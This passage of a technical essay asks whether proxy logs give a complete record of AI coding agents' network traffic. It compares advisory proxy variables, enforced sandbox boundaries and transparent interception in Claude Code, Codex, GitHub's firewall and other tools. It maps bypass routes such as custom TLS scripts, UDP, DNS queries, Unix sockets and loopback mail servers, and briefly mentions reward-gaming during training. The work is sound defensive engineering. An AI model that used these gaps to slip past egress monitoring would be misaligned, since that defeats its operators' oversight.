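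Two contradictory lists in a customer's environment caused the outage that led to GitLab's comparison. The customer had set `NO_PROXY` correctly, but a configuration fault had left an old `no_proxy` with the wrong domain. GitLab's Go services read `NO_PROXY` first and worked. A Ruby service read `no_proxy` first and sent an internal call to the proxy, which refused it. Users could push code from the command line but not edit it on the website, and finding the cause took a weekend.

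That mistake caused a visible failure. The opposite mistake, an old entry that wrongly exempts an outside host, would have let the client connect directly without leaving a log line, so nobody would have had a reason to investigate. GitLab came across a similar case by accident. The failing call used gRPC, a system for calls between services, which ignores the proxy setting if the proxy's own address begins with `https://`. If the customer had used such an address, the call would have gone directly to its destination and the fault would have stayed hidden.

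### Three ways that cooperation fails

Some clients never read the variables, including Java, Gradle, Node.js without its switch, and any script that opens its own connection, like the one in attempt D. A developer who has never worked behind a proxy has little reason to add support for one.

The usual variables cover web requests, and a database driver has no corresponding variable to read. In principle, a CONNECT tunnel could carry the driver's TCP connection, because the proxy only copies bytes. But the driver would need code to request the tunnel, and the proxy would have to allow the port. INNOQ's proxy accepts CONNECT only for port 443. SOCKS, a more general proxy protocol, can also carry non-web traffic, but it also needs client support.

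UDP traffic is even harder to proxy because an ordinary CONNECT tunnel carries a TCP stream. A client that prefers HTTP/3 may fall back to an older version of HTTP when it finds a proxy setting, and the proxy will then record its requests. Without that fallback, the client will send its packets directly. Proxy settings also don't cover DNS queries that a program sends itself.

In the third kind of failure, a program supports the variables but overrides them. HTTPX, another Python library, uses them by default but sends requests directly if the program sets `trust_env=False`. In Node.js, the switch does not affect a program that supplies its own connection manager (called an "agent", though not an AI agent). In newer versions, a program can also call `http.setGlobalProxyFromEnv` to replace the proxy settings while it runs.

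In Requests, the environment variables override a proxy set for a whole session, but a proxy passed with an individual request overrides the environment variables. A developer can easily test code that sets the proxy one way and release code that sets it the other way.

This can happen without bad intent. A developer might set a client to ignore environment settings because a colleague's office proxy kept breaking the tests, or start a test suite with an empty environment so that it behaves the same on every machine. When an agent runs that code months later, its connections bypass the proxy for reasons unrelated to the agent.

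### The case for advisory settings

Despite these gaps, the variables are a sensible first measure. A user can set them without administrator rights on both macOS and Linux, for one command or a whole session.

Proxy environment variables break few tools. A program that doesn't support them keeps working as before, whereas an enforced explicit proxy would cut it off. The variables therefore suit a developer who wants to see roughly what an agent does before deciding what to allow. Problems are also fairly easy to diagnose, because the developer can print the variables, unset them and rerun the command. If the command works only without them, the problem is probably in the proxy, its rules or its certificate.

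Much of an agent's ordinary traffic comes from clients that follow the proxy variables. simedw lists curl, Requests and the Anthropic and OpenAI libraries, and INNOQ reports that the agents themselves follow them too. The variables therefore work well for measuring model usage, as V7 does for billing, because model calls mostly come from a few known libraries that the operator chose.

V7's placeholder keys make that record more reliable, because a model call that bypassed the proxy would reach the provider with a useless key and fail. V7's own model calls must therefore go through the proxy to succeed, even where the network does not enforce this. An operator can also compare the totals with the provider's invoice, which the agent cannot alter. Neither safeguard covers a program that uses its own key or a destination that needs no key.

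### Why a missing line proves little

A line in the proxy log for a request to `registry.npmjs.org` shows that the proxy received that request. A missing line is weaker evidence that no request was made, because advisory settings fail premise 2 and a program may have contacted the host directly.

It may seem that a log covering 99% of connections would be good enough. Let q be the probability that the proxy would have recorded a particular contact if that contact had taken place. Assuming that the log contains no false entry for the host, Bayes' rule gives

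```
odds of contact, given no line = odds of contact beforehand × (1 − q)
```

If q is 0.99, the missing line divides the odds of contact by 100. But q has to describe the program that would have made this contact, and the average over all traffic may be a poor guide to it. A missing line is strong evidence against contact by a plain curl command with correct settings, because q is close to 1, but it doesn't change the odds for the script in attempt D, where q is 0.

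The unrecorded connections are also a biased sample, because they come from unusual programs, unusual protocols and code with its own network settings, which is where an investigator would look for a leak. Hostile code would belong in this group too, since it has every reason to avoid the proxy. Recording more connections from well-behaved clients raises the average coverage but gives the operator no information about these programs. If a log is complete by construction, q is 1 for every program, and the operator doesn't have to guess which one was responsible for a leak.

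### The eight attempts on an open network

Suppose the operator sets all the proxy variables correctly, in both upper and lower case, with none of the destinations on the exclusion list, and leaves the network open.

| Attempt | Does the flow leave? | Proxy log | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: `curl`, permitted host | Yes | Allowed | curl reads the variables |
| B: `npm`, permitted host | Yes | Allowed | npm reads the variables |
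| C: `curl`, forbidden host | No | Refused | curl asks the proxy, which rejects the destination |
| D: script with its own TLS connection | Yes | No line | The script never reads the variables |
| E: database driver | Yes | No line | The driver has no proxy support |
| F: HTTP/3 client | Yes | No line | The client sends UDP packets directly |
| G: program with its own DNS query | Yes | No line | The program sends the query straight to the resolver |

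Six flows leave the sandbox, and the proxy records two of them, A and B. It also logs its refusal of C. In the definition's notation, E(p) is {A, B, D, E, F, G} and R(p) is {A, B, C}, so D, E, F and G have no record. No firewall is blocking traffic, so there is no drop log they might appear in.

H also reaches its destination, since variables set inside the sandbox don't affect a program outside it.

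The three lines in the log accurately record two permitted downloads and one blocked request, which looks reassuring. But the proxy could block C only because curl sent the request through it. If the script in D had tried to contact the same forbidden host, the connection would have succeeded, and the log would still show only the blocked request.

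## Explicit proxies enforced by removing every other route

An operator can keep the proxy variables and block every other network route out of the sandbox. Programs still get the proxy's address from the variables, but the operating system or the network stops any program that ignores them from connecting directly.

Many of the faults in the previous section then become visible. An old `NO_PROXY` entry or a Node.js program run without its proxy switch causes a direct connection, which nobody notices on an open network. Behind an enforced boundary that connection fails, and someone has to investigate.

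Developers of agent sandboxes have built such boundaries in at least four ways: an empty network with a relay to the proxy, macOS rules that permit a single port, packet filtering, and checks on the system call that opens a connection.

### An empty network namespace with a relay

On Linux, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use a program called bubblewrap to run commands in a separate network namespace. The namespace contains only a loopback interface, which a machine uses to talk to itself at the address 127.0.0.1, so packets for any other machine have no route out. The operator doesn't have to list forbidden routes, and so can't leave one open by forgetting to list it.

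The namespace also cuts the sandbox off from the proxy. If the proxy listens at 127.0.0.1 on the host, a program in the sandbox can't reach it, because the sandbox's 127.0.0.1 belongs to a different loopback interface. A Unix domain socket solves this problem, according to comments in the source code of *koda-sandbox 0.3.0*, a sandbox library whose developer borrowed the design from Codex. The socket lets two processes on one machine exchange data through a file system path instead of a network address, so it works across network namespaces.

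*Network filter*, the documentation for a tool named agent-sandbox, describes the whole arrangement:

1. A proxy on the host opens two Unix sockets, one for HTTP and one for SOCKS, in a directory that only the user can access.
2. Bubblewrap makes that directory visible inside the sandbox.
3. A relay inside the sandbox listens on two loopback ports, 44889 and 44890, and copies bytes between them and the two sockets.
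4. The launcher points `HTTP_PROXY`, `HTTPS_PROXY` and `ALL_PROXY` at the relay.

In attempt B, `npm` reads `HTTPS_PROXY`, connects to port 44889 and sends its CONNECT request. The relay copies the request to the Unix socket without interpreting it. The proxy, which runs outside the namespace, checks the hostname and opens the connection to the registry. For `npm`, this is the same exchange as with any explicit proxy. Each agent-sandbox session needs about 25 MB of memory for the proxy and about 25 MB for the relay, so twenty agents on one machine need roughly 1 GB.

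Claude Code uses `socat`, a general-purpose relay program, for the same job. Codex's proxy listens on a TCP port, so Codex needs a second relay on the host between the Unix socket and that port. OpenAI added this in February 2026 in the code change *feat(linux-sandbox): implement proxy-only egress via TCP-UDS-TCP bridge*. Until then, Codex's proxy-only mode on Linux gave commands no network access, because it had no way to enforce the restriction. The new version stops with an error if it finds no proxy address it can route to. A later description of Codex's Linux helper, *linux sandbox*, gives the same design.

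### Why other Unix sockets need a filter

Any other Unix socket that a sandboxed program can open crosses the namespace in the same way as the relay's socket, which creates a risk. Many services on a Linux machine take requests over Unix sockets, and some have network access. If one of these services sends data for a sandboxed program, the traffic leaves from the service's own process and the proxy doesn't record it. Anthropic gives the example of Docker's control socket, which effectively grants access to the whole host.

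Codex closes these routes with seccomp, a kernel feature that lets a process limit the system calls that it and its child processes can make. To open a new socket, a program calls `socket` with the type of address it wants. Codex's filter allows only the Internet types, IPv4 and IPv6, and blocks all others, including Unix sockets. Internet sockets are safe to allow because they can reach only the relay from inside the namespace.

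The relay itself needs a Unix socket, so Codex starts it before installing the filter and then runs the agent's command under the filter. The filter also blocks `ptrace`, which lets one process control another, and `io_uring`, which lets a process queue operations without a separate system call for each.

The proxy-only filter may break some tools because it also refuses Unix sockets between a program and its child processes. According to a comment in the Codex code, `cargo clippy`, which checks Rust code, depends on these sockets. The filter Codex uses when the network is off permits them.

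In Claude Code, the filter for Unix sockets is an optional package that the user installs separately. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole file system, so they may find sockets that belong to other services. Anthropic gives an example from Windows, where the Linux subsystem starts Windows programs by passing a request over a Unix socket, so without the filter a sandboxed command can start a program outside the sandbox. On Linux, premise 2 therefore depends on a component that Claude Code does not require. An operator who relies on the log should install the filter and leave `allowAllUnixSockets` off.

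### Seatbelt rules on macOS

macOS has no network namespaces, but it includes Seatbelt, a framework that attaches a list of rules to a process. The kernel checks the process's operations against these rules, and its child processes inherit them. The koda-sandbox code shows the one line that an explicit proxy needs:

```
(allow network-outbound (remote tcp "localhost:PORT"))
```

`PORT` stands for the proxy's port number. If the profile denies all other outbound connections, the sandboxed command can reach only the proxy. It needs no relay because it shares the Mac's loopback interface with the proxy. In attempt A, `curl` reads the variable and connects to the permitted port. In attempt D, the script tries to connect to a remote address, and the kernel returns "Operation not permitted".

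Enforcing an explicit proxy only requires blocking every other route out of the sandbox, which Seatbelt can do on macOS. httpjail's strong mode also needs connections to be redirected. Seatbelt doesn't do this, so httpjail has only its weak mode on macOS.

The shared loopback is also a weakness. Claude Code's `allowLocalBinding` setting lets sandboxed commands reach every port on the Mac's loopback, which is useful when, for example, a test needs a local database. Anthropic warns that a local service without a login, such as a debugger, can then act outside the sandbox on the command's behalf. The setting has no effect on Linux, where each command has a private loopback. Another setting, `allowAppleEvents`, lets sandboxed commands launch other applications outside the sandbox. Both settings are off by default, and turning either on weakens premise 2.

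### Firewall rules for an account or a sandbox

A firewall can enforce the same restriction on a network that otherwise works normally. The operator has to distinguish the sandbox's packets from the machine's other traffic, and can do this by the user account that sent them or the interface they arrive on.

*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a set-up that uses both methods for one developer on one laptop. All traffic goes through tinyproxy, a small forward proxy at 10.201.0.1:3128, which accepts only CONNECT requests to port 443 on allowlisted hosts.

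When the agent needs the graphics card, it runs in a container under its own account, with the user ID 1001. Linux's packet filter, nftables, can match a packet by the account that owns the socket:

```
sent by user 1001 to 10.201.0.1, port 3128    accept
sent by user 1001 to anywhere else            reject
```

The container removes the agent's administrative privileges and prevents it from gaining new ones, so the agent can't switch to an account that the rules don't cover. But if a service running under another account makes a connection at the agent's request, the packets carry that account's ID and the rules don't block them.

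Winninger prefers account rules to bubblewrap because they still apply no matter what namespaces the agent creates inside its container. This is an advantage over a namespace with a working network and its own rules. It matters less for the empty namespaces in Claude Code and Codex, because any namespace a program creates inside an empty one is also empty.

When the agent doesn't need the graphics card, it runs in a virtual machine. The host can't identify which account inside the virtual machine sent a packet, so the rules match the machine's network interface instead. They allow traffic to the proxy's port, DHCP (which assigns the machine its address) and ICMP (the protocol behind `ping`). A default rule stops the host from forwarding any packets, so the DHCP and ICMP packets end at the host. On a strict reading of the completeness definition, though, they still count as flows that leave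 the sandbox without a proxy record.

Rules from different tables can interfere with each other. A permanent table in this set-up drops the agent account's traffic to private networks, one of which contains the proxy's address. Winninger's script adds an exception to a different table, but Winninger also notes that a rejection in any table overrides an acceptance elsewhere, so the exception shouldn't work, at least as described. A mistake of this kind would at worst cut the agent off from the proxy. Winninger calls the code a prototype and tested only how well a small model finds backdoors in code, so the paper offers a design for the network rules but no evidence of how well they work.

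V7's system runs in production. The isolated Docker network that simedw tried second, after the variables alone, left the agent able to reach every port that the proxy's container exposed, as well as any other container on that network. The final version gives each agent run its own bridge, a virtual network switch, and its own chain of firewall rules. Linux checks them in this order:

1. Accept packets that belong to a connection already open.
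2. Accept loopback traffic.
3. Drop ICMP.
4. Drop UDP.
5. Drop new TCP connections above a set rate.
6. Drop new TCP connections above a set number at once.
7. Accept packets to a destination in the permitted set, and log and drop the rest.

The permitted set contains one entry, the proxy's address and port. Rule 1 accepts open connections, but this doesn't create another route, because a connection can open only after rule 7 accepts its first packet.

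These rules apply only to packets that the host forwards to other machines. Packets addressed to the host itself go through a different chain, so V7 adds a rule there that drops everything from the bridge except traffic to the proxy's port. The rules also apply only to IPv4, so V7 disables IPv6 on the bridge. Omitting either measure would have left a route open even though the seven rules were correct. The design also assumes that the sandbox has no permission to change the host's firewall, as premise 4 requires.

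### Checking each `connect` call

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) enforces use of the proxy when a program makes a system call to open a connection. It uses seccomp to pause selected system calls and pass them to a supervising process, which allows or denies each one before the kernel carries it out. For `connect`, the supervisor allows connections to the loopback address and to the proxy, and denies all others with a permission error.

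At this level, the supervisor receives only an address and a port, so a package download and a theft of data can both look like a connection to port 443. The proxy therefore decrypts web traffic and passes the method, address and body of each request to a language model, which judges whether the request is safe and necessary for the task. The proxy also accepts SOCKS connections for other TCP protocols, but for these the model receives only the destination host and port.

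In tests with 340 attacks on a coding agent, AgentBouncer reduced the attacks' success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. It added 47 seconds to the average task. In two of 100 network attacks, the model judged the connection to the attacker safe. These figures measure the decisions about files, programs and requests together. They don't show whether every flow reached the proxy, which the log's completeness depends on.

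The rule for `connect` may not cover all UDP traffic, because a program can send a UDP packet without calling `connect`, by giving the address in the call that sends the data. Joos and Pradel write that their filter intercepts network system calls in general, so it may cover these calls too, but they don't mention them in the stated rule. The outcome of attempts F and G, which both use UDP, depends on whether the filter intercepts them. A supervisor also has to make sure that the kernel uses the address the supervisor checked, because a program can change its own memory after the check.

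Joos and Pradel allow loopback connections because, they argue, these never leave the development environment and so can't leak data. This is true in their tests, where the agent's tools run in a separate container, as long as no service in the container forwards data. The argument is weaker on a developer's own machine or a shared server. agent-sandbox has a network filter because of mail servers on shared research computers. Such a server often listens on the loopback address, accepts messages from any local user without a login, and sends them out under that user's name. A program could send data out through it while connecting only to 127.0.0.1.

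### Having a proxy and enforcing one

In Codex, the `network_access` setting determines whether commands have network access, and the separate `network_proxy` setting restricts that access when it is on. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes three combinations of the two settings. The first row below is the default.

| `network_access` | `network_proxy` | What commands can reach | Proxy log |
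|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Nothing | Empty |
| Off | On | Nothing, because the proxy setting has no effect | Empty |
| On | Off | Any destination, directly | Empty |
| On | On | Destinations that the policy allows | Connections through the proxy |

Any of the configurations in the first three rows can produce an empty log. In two of them the log is complete, because no traffic left the sandbox. In the other, the agent may have contacted any host without the log recording it. An investigator therefore has to know how both settings were configured during the run before treating an empty log as evidence that no traffic left.

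Codex has a separate setting for exporting its events, including the proxy's decisions to allow or deny a connection, but it is off by default. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a company-wide configuration that turns on both the proxy and the export. The configuration allows expected domains, blocks `pastebin.com` and asks for approval of unfamiliar domains. According to *network proxy*, a description of the proxy's code, the record of a refusal can include the server's address, the protocol, the reason and an identifier for the conversation. An investigator can use that identifier to connect a refusal to a particular session, which isn't possible with httpjail's log lines.

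Claude Code's sandbox is also off by default. An operator can replace the built-in proxy with one that logs traffic. Claude Code has separate HTTP and SOCKS proxy ports, and Anthropic notes that a sandboxed command can connect to either. If the operator replaces only the HTTP proxy, a program can still send traffic through the built-in SOCKS proxy, and that traffic won't appear in the operator's log. Both ports need to lead to a logging proxy. The replacement also has to filter the traffic sent to it, because Claude Code's own domain lists no longer apply to that traffic.

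The allowlist doesn't affect how complete the proxy's record is. In Claude Code's most permissive mode, the proxy allows hosts that aren't on the list unless the operator has locked it. The traffic still goes through the proxy, so a proxy that logs every connection would have a complete record even if the agent could contact almost any host.

### What stops working

An enforced explicit proxy blocks programs that can't use a proxy, even when the operator has allowed the destination. Anthropic says that in Claude Code this affects plain `ssh`, most database drivers and everything that doesn't use TCP, including HTTP/3 and `ping`. agent-sandbox has the same limits, and its documentation also lists tools that look up hostnames, such as `dig`, and distributed computing software whose processes connect to each other directly.

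Adding a host to the allowlist doesn't help these programs, because they never reach the component that checks the list. The error message shows which kind of failure has occurred:

| | The program bypasses the proxy | The proxy refuses the host |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Linux | "Network is unreachable" or a name resolution error | An approval prompt or a 403 error |
| Claude Code on macOS | "Operation not permitted" or a name resolution error | An approval prompt or a 403 error |
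| Line in a log of requests to the proxy | No | Yes |

403 is the HTTP status code for a forbidden request. A program can receive it only if it has spoken to the proxy.

A developer can sometimes make an incompatible program work by sending its traffic through the proxy. On Linux, Claude Code tunnels Git over SSH through the proxy once the user has allowed the host. On macOS, the tunnel can't authenticate to the proxy, so Git over SSH fails. The agent-sandbox documentation shows how to configure `ssh` to use the relay's SOCKS port. These connections appear in the log like any others.

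Codex's proxy accepts SOCKS connections by default and also allows UDP over SOCKS. That could help programs like the one in attempt F, but few of them support it. The Linux relay from February 2026 carries only TCP, so the UDP option probably doesn't work there.

For other programs, Anthropic's documented remedy is to run the command outside the sandbox, where it has full network access and the proxy doesn't log its traffic. The restriction can therefore lead an operator to make exceptions that leave more records missing than the original program would have. A team whose tests need a database on every run should probably try to route that connection through the proxy, or choose a different design.

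### Drop logs

The proxy log can be complete without blocked attempts, but an operator may still want a record of them, for example to find out what a broken test tried to reach. That record has to come from whatever blocked the attempts.

| Boundary | How a direct attempt fails | What can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty namespace | The kernel finds no route and sends no packet | A log of system calls |
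| Seatbelt | The kernel refuses the operation | A log of Seatbelt's denials |
| Firewall | The firewall discards or rejects the packet | A logging rule placed before the rule that discards it |
| `connect` mediation | The supervisor denies the call | The supervisor's own log |

A host firewall can't keep a drop log for an agent in an empty network namespace, because the agent's connection attempts never produce a packet. Codex's command for testing its macOS sandbox has a `--log-denials` option that records what Seatbelt blocked. OpenAI lists no such option for the Linux version. AgentBouncer keeps an audit log of its decisions, which average about 28,000 per task. If the log includes denied `connect` calls, it can serve as a drop log.

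V7's firewall keeps a drop log, but only rule 7 writes to it. Before traffic reaches that rule, rules 3 and 4 drop all ICMP and UDP packets, and rules 5 and 6 drop excess TCP connections, so none of these drops are logged. simedw describes the list of rules as rough, and the production rules may differ.

Many ordinary failures would be missing from such a log. A program that ignores the proxy variables usually starts by looking up a hostname. V7 has removed DNS from the sandbox, so the lookup fails and the program never tries to connect. The drop log records a program only if it already knows the IP address, as the programs in attempts D and E do. Logging UDP packets before dropping them would also catch programs that send their own DNS queries, but not those that give up because the sandbox has no resolver configured, since they send nothing.

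A log entry for a dropped packet, if one exists, contains less information than a proxy log entry. It shows an address and a port but usually no hostname, because the program would have sent the hostname after the connection opened.

### The eight attempts behind an enforced explicit proxy

Suppose the operator sets the same proxy variables as before and adds V7's firewall rules.

| Attempt | Does the flow leave? | Proxy log | Drop log |
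|---|---|---|---|
| A: `curl`, permitted host | Yes | Allowed | No line |
| B: `npm`, permitted host | Yes | Allowed | No line |
| C: `curl`, forbidden host | No | Refused | No line |
| D: script with its own TLS connection | No | No line | Address and port 443 |
| E: database driver | No | No line | Address and port 5432 |
| F: HTTP/3 client | No | No line | No line, because rule 4 drops UDP first |
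| G: program with its own DNS query | No | No line | No line, because rule 4 drops UDP first |

With every other route removed, two flows leave the sandbox, A and B, and the proxy records both. On the open network, six flows leave and the proxy records the same two. The proxy log has the same three lines in both cases, so you can't tell from the log alone which network produced it.

In the definition's notation, E(p) is now {A, B} and R(p) is still {A, B, C}, so the log is complete for these programs. If the four premises hold, the log is also complete for any other program, and a host's absence from it means that no program inside the boundary exchanged data with that host directly.

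The proxy log records only three of the seven attempts, and the drop log adds D and E. F and G appear in neither log, although a rule that logs UDP packets before dropping them would record both. Replacing the firewall with an empty namespace would not change which two flows leave the sandbox, but D and E would also go unrecorded unless the operator logged system calls.

The firewall blocks D even though its destination is on the allowlist, because the script doesn't send the request through the proxy. H still reaches its destination because the tool server runs outside the boundary, where these rules don't apply.

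## Transparent interception by redirecting connections

The script in attempt D failed behind an enforced explicit proxy. With transparent interception, it can connect as it normally does, and the proxy can still allow or refuse the connection and log it.

### One redirected connection

Suppose a host machine forwards the sandbox's packets and runs the proxy on port 8080. The script in attempt D tries to connect to a permitted server at 198.51.100.7.

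1. The script asks for a TCP connection to 198.51.100.7, port 443. It has no proxy setting and doesn't look for one.
2. The first packet leaves the sandbox with that destination and arrives at the host.
3. A firewall rule on the host matches the packet and changes its destination to the host's own address, port 8080. The kernel stores the old and new destinations in its connection-tracking table, a list of the connections it is handling.
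4. The proxy accepts the connection. The kernel rewrites the replies so that they appear to come from 198.51.100.7.
5. The proxy asks the kernel where the connection was originally going, and the kernel returns 198.51.100.7, port 443.
6. The proxy applies its policy and writes a log line. If the policy allows the connection, the proxy opens a second one to the server and copies bytes between the two.

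The kernel applies the rule only to the first packet and then treats the rest of the connection in the same way.

The script starts its TLS negotiation as soon as step 4 is complete. It sends no CONNECT request, because it treats the connection as a direct one to the server. The proxy therefore has to support interception. Plain HTTP has a similar difficulty, because a client configured to use a proxy puts the full URL in its request, while other clients send only the path and put the host in a separate header. mitmproxy's *Transparent Proxying* therefore lists two components that an operator has to add: a mechanism that redirects connections, and a module that gets the original destination from that mechanism.

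### REDIRECT, DNAT and TPROXY

Linux's packet filter offers three actions for step 3.

| Action | Effect on the packet | How the proxy learns the original destination |
|---|---|---|
| REDIRECT | Changes the destination to the machine's own address and a chosen port | It asks the kernel, using `SO_ORIGINAL_DST` |
| DNAT | Changes the destination to any address and port, including one on another machine | The same way, but only if the proxy shares a network namespace with the rule |
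| TPROXY | Leaves the destination unchanged and hands the packet to the proxy | It reads the local address of the connection it has accepted, which is still the server's |

A program can read the socket option `SO_ORIGINAL_DST` to find the original destination of one of its redirected connections. The kernel looks up this destination in a connection-tracking table. Each network namespace has its own table, so if a DNAT rule in one container sends traffic to a proxy in another, the proxy can't recover the destination this way. It has to rely on what the client sends, such as the host header in an HTTP request.

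TPROXY takes more work to set up. The operator has to add a routing rule that makes the kernel deliver the diverted packets locally, and the proxy needs permission to accept connections for addresses that don't belong to the machine. But TPROXY also works with UDP, which `SO_ORIGINAL_DST` doesn't support.

The rule also has to be in the right chain, or list of rules. Packets that arrive from another machine, a virtual machine or another namespace pass through the PREROUTING chain before the kernel decides where to send them, while packets from programs on the machine itself pass through the OUTPUT chain. A container's packets go through OUTPUT inside the container and then PREROUTING on the host, so an operator can redirect them at either point. TPROXY works only in PREROUTING, so a local program's packets have to be routed through the loopback interface to reach it.

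### mitmproxy's sample rules

mitmproxy's Linux instructions contain four redirection rules. Here they are for a sandbox whose packets arrive on an interface called `sandbox0`:

```
iptables  -t nat -A PREROUTING -i sandbox0 -p tcp --dport 80  -j REDIRECT --to-port 8080
iptables  -t nat -A PREROUTING -i sandbox0 -p tcp --dport 443 -j REDIRECT --to-port 8080
ip6tables -t nat -A PREROUTING -i sandbox0 -p tcp --dport 80  -j REDIRECT --to-port 8080
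ip6tables -t nat -A PREROUTING -i sandbox0 -p tcp --dport 443 -j REDIRECT --to-port 8080
```

The first line redirects HTTP over IPv4:

- `iptables` is the command that edits the IPv4 packet filter.
- `-t nat` selects the table for rules that translate addresses.
- `-A PREROUTING` appends the rule to the chain for arriving packets.
- `-i sandbox0` limits the rule to packets that arrive on the sandbox's interface.
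- `-p tcp --dport 80` limits it further, to TCP packets for port 80.
- `-j REDIRECT --to-port 8080` sends whatever matches to port 8080 on this machine, where mitmproxy listens.

The second line does the same for HTTPS on port 443. The last two lines repeat the first two for IPv6, which has a separate filter in this set-up. Without them, a program that connects to an IPv6 address on either port would bypass the proxy.

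The proxy's own connections to servers must not match these rules, or the rules would redirect each one back to the proxy, which would then open another. They don't match here because the proxy's packets start on the machine itself and never arrive on `sandbox0`.

If the agent runs directly on the same machine as the proxy, the interface can't separate their traffic. mitmproxy then puts the rules in the OUTPUT chain and runs the proxy under its own account, which the rules exclude:

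```
iptables -t nat -A OUTPUT -p tcp -m owner ! --uid-owner proxyuser --dport 443 -j REDIRECT --to-port 8080
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule applies to every account except `proxyuser`. Any program running as `proxyuser` can connect directly, so an operator who relies on the log has to prevent the agent's commands from running under that account.

On macOS, mitmproxy uses the system's packet filter, which can redirect only inbound traffic. The mitmproxy documentation gives a two-rule workaround for traffic from programs on the Mac itself. The first rule selects outgoing web connections by user account and sends them to the loopback interface, where the second redirects them to the proxy. Coder said httpjail has only its weak mode on macOS because traffic there cannot be selected by user. If the workaround still works on current versions, macOS could also redirect the web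 traffic of an agent with its own account. The setup would still need a rule to block the agent's other traffic.

### Why redirection needs a default drop

Before adding its four rules, mitmproxy turns on IP forwarding, which makes the machine pass on packets addressed to other machines. The rules then redirect TCP traffic on two ports to the proxy. They don't affect a database connection on port 5432, a DNS query or an HTTP/3 packet, so the machine forwards these directly to the Internet. This suits mitmproxy's main purpose, inspecting the web traffic of a test device, but the proxy log will omit the traffic that the rules don't redirect.

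Freestyle's *How to Inspect Sandbox Traffic with mitmproxy*, a guide from a company that rents out virtual machines for agents, applies the same method to sandboxes. The sandbox's default routes lead through an encrypted tunnel to a separate machine, called the exit node, which redirects TCP ports 80 and 443 to mitmproxy. Another rule rejects UDP packets for port 443, so that HTTP/3 clients fall back to HTTPS over TCP, which the proxy can read. The exit node forwards all other traffic without passing it through the proxy, so premise 2 fails even though the tunnel is the only way out of the sandbox. Freestyle acknowledges this and advises operators to narrow the forwarding policy if a workload must not use other protocols.

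The same guide describes an explicit version, which gives the sandbox no default route, allows it to reach only the proxy's port, and sets the proxy variables. The guide's explicit set-up is enforced and its transparent one is advisory, which is the reverse of httpjail's two modes.

To enforce redirection, an operator adds filter rules that block whatever it doesn't capture:

```
from the sandbox to the proxy's port     accept
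from the sandbox to anywhere else        log and drop
```

Linux redirects a packet before it applies these filter rules. By then, a redirected connection has the proxy as its destination and matches the first rule. Everything else still has its original destination and matches the second, so the operator doesn't have to list the ports and protocols to block.

As in V7's set-up, the host needs drop rules for both the packets it forwards and the packets addressed to it, and these rules must cover IPv6 unless the operator disables it.

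Operators of server software ran into this limit before coding agents existed. Istio, a system for managing traffic between services, can place a proxy called a sidecar next to each service and redirect the service's TCP traffic to it, but not UDP or ICMP. Istio's documentation warns that a compromised service can bypass its sidecar, and advises operators who need enforcement to add network policies that the service can't change.

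### GitHub's Agentic Workflow Firewall

GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* describes a tool that combines redirection with a default drop. The tool runs the agent in one container and Squid, an open-source proxy, in another, and connects them through a private Docker network. Docker (2026) reports that GitHub's workflows also began to support Docker's own sandboxes, which use small virtual machines, in July 2026. The details below apply to the container version.

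Inside the agent's container, DNAT rules change the destination of TCP traffic on ports 80 and 443 to Squid's address, 172.30.0.10, port 3128. The host has a second set of rules for traffic from any container on the private network. In GitHub's simplified listing, the host checks them in this order:

1. Accept everything that comes from Squid's address.
2. Accept UDP packets to port 53 at two Google DNS resolvers.
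3. Accept TCP packets to Squid.
4. Drop everything else.

The first rule exempts the proxy by its address, and the last drops any traffic that no earlier rule matched. According to GitHub, if the redirection rules fail to load, the agent's traffic heads directly for its destination and the host drops it. The log stays complete, but web programs that depend on redirection stop working.

GitHub overstates the protection when it counts the host's rules, the redirection and Squid's allowlist as three enforcement points and writes that an attacker "must defeat all three to exfiltrate data". The redirection adds little enforcement, since the host's rules block direct traffic without it. GitHub also acknowledges in its list of failures that traffic would bypass the proxy if someone with administrator rights on the host removed those rules. An attacker could also send data out through permitted sites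 that accept uploads.

The DNS rule leaves a gap in the proxy log, because it permits queries to either of the two Google resolvers to leave the boundary without passing through Squid.

GitHub's firewall also sets proxy variables for HTTPS, so most clients send Squid an ordinary CONNECT request. Its developers deliberately leave lowercase `http_proxy` unset. curl accepts that variable only in lower case, because of the httpoxy vulnerability, so it finds no proxy for a plain HTTP request and tries to connect directly. The redirection rules then send the request to Squid. This does not explain why the developers prefer redirection to an explicit proxy setting for plain HTTP.

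For HTTPS, the firewall may be less transparent than its description suggests. In GitHub's example, an agent connects to `api.github.com` on port 443, the firewall redirects the connection, and Squid reads a CONNECT request from it. But a client would send CONNECT only if it knew about the proxy, in which case it would connect to Squid directly and the redirection rule wouldn't apply.

In at least one version of the firewall, Squid's port is a forward-proxy port that doesn't support interception. When a program ignores the proxy variables, the firewall redirects its HTTPS connection to Squid, which receives the start of a TLS negotiation instead of a CONNECT request, and the connection fails. Redirection would therefore not help Attempt D in that version, and the attempt would fail as it does behind an enforced explicit proxy. Squid might log a malformed request, but the entry would probably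 not name the host. The log of outbound traffic would still be complete, because no traffic from the attempt would get past Squid.

GitHub considered a network namespace with no outside connection but rejected it, arguing that tool servers start child processes and each would need its own setup. This reason is hard to accept as stated, because child processes inherit their parent's namespace, and Claude Code and Codex depend on that inheritance. A better argument for redirection is that programs without proxy support can keep working, but this requires a proxy that accepts intercepted connections.

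The firewall keeps two logs. Squid records web requests with its decision on each, and the kernel records blocked traffic and other protocols. GitHub's *CLI Reference* describes an option, `--with-pid`, that adds the name and number of the process behind each request, such as `curl`. httpjail's format lacks this information. The option works only while someone is following the log live, so an operator can't add process names after the run.

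The firewall can't record everything the agent does with its permitted connections. GitHub's *Under the hood* therefore describes a setup in which the firewall records network destinations, and the components that handle model calls and tool calls record those separately.

### Beam's user-space network stack

The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a different way to intercept connections. The company Reflection trained Beam, an open-weight language model for coding and agent work, partly through more than 100 million attempts at tasks in disposable sandboxes over four weeks. The agents needed a network to install packages and use services, but unrestricted access could harm outside systems, through the agents' behavior or the number of requests, and could help the model obtain rewards without doing the task.

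A network stack is the software that turns packets into connections, and it is normally part of the kernel. Reflection takes the stack from gVisor, a sandboxing system that has its own, and uses it as a library in an ordinary program, with one instance of the program for each sandbox. A connection passes through it roughly as follows:

1. A program in the sandbox sends a packet to the real server's address.
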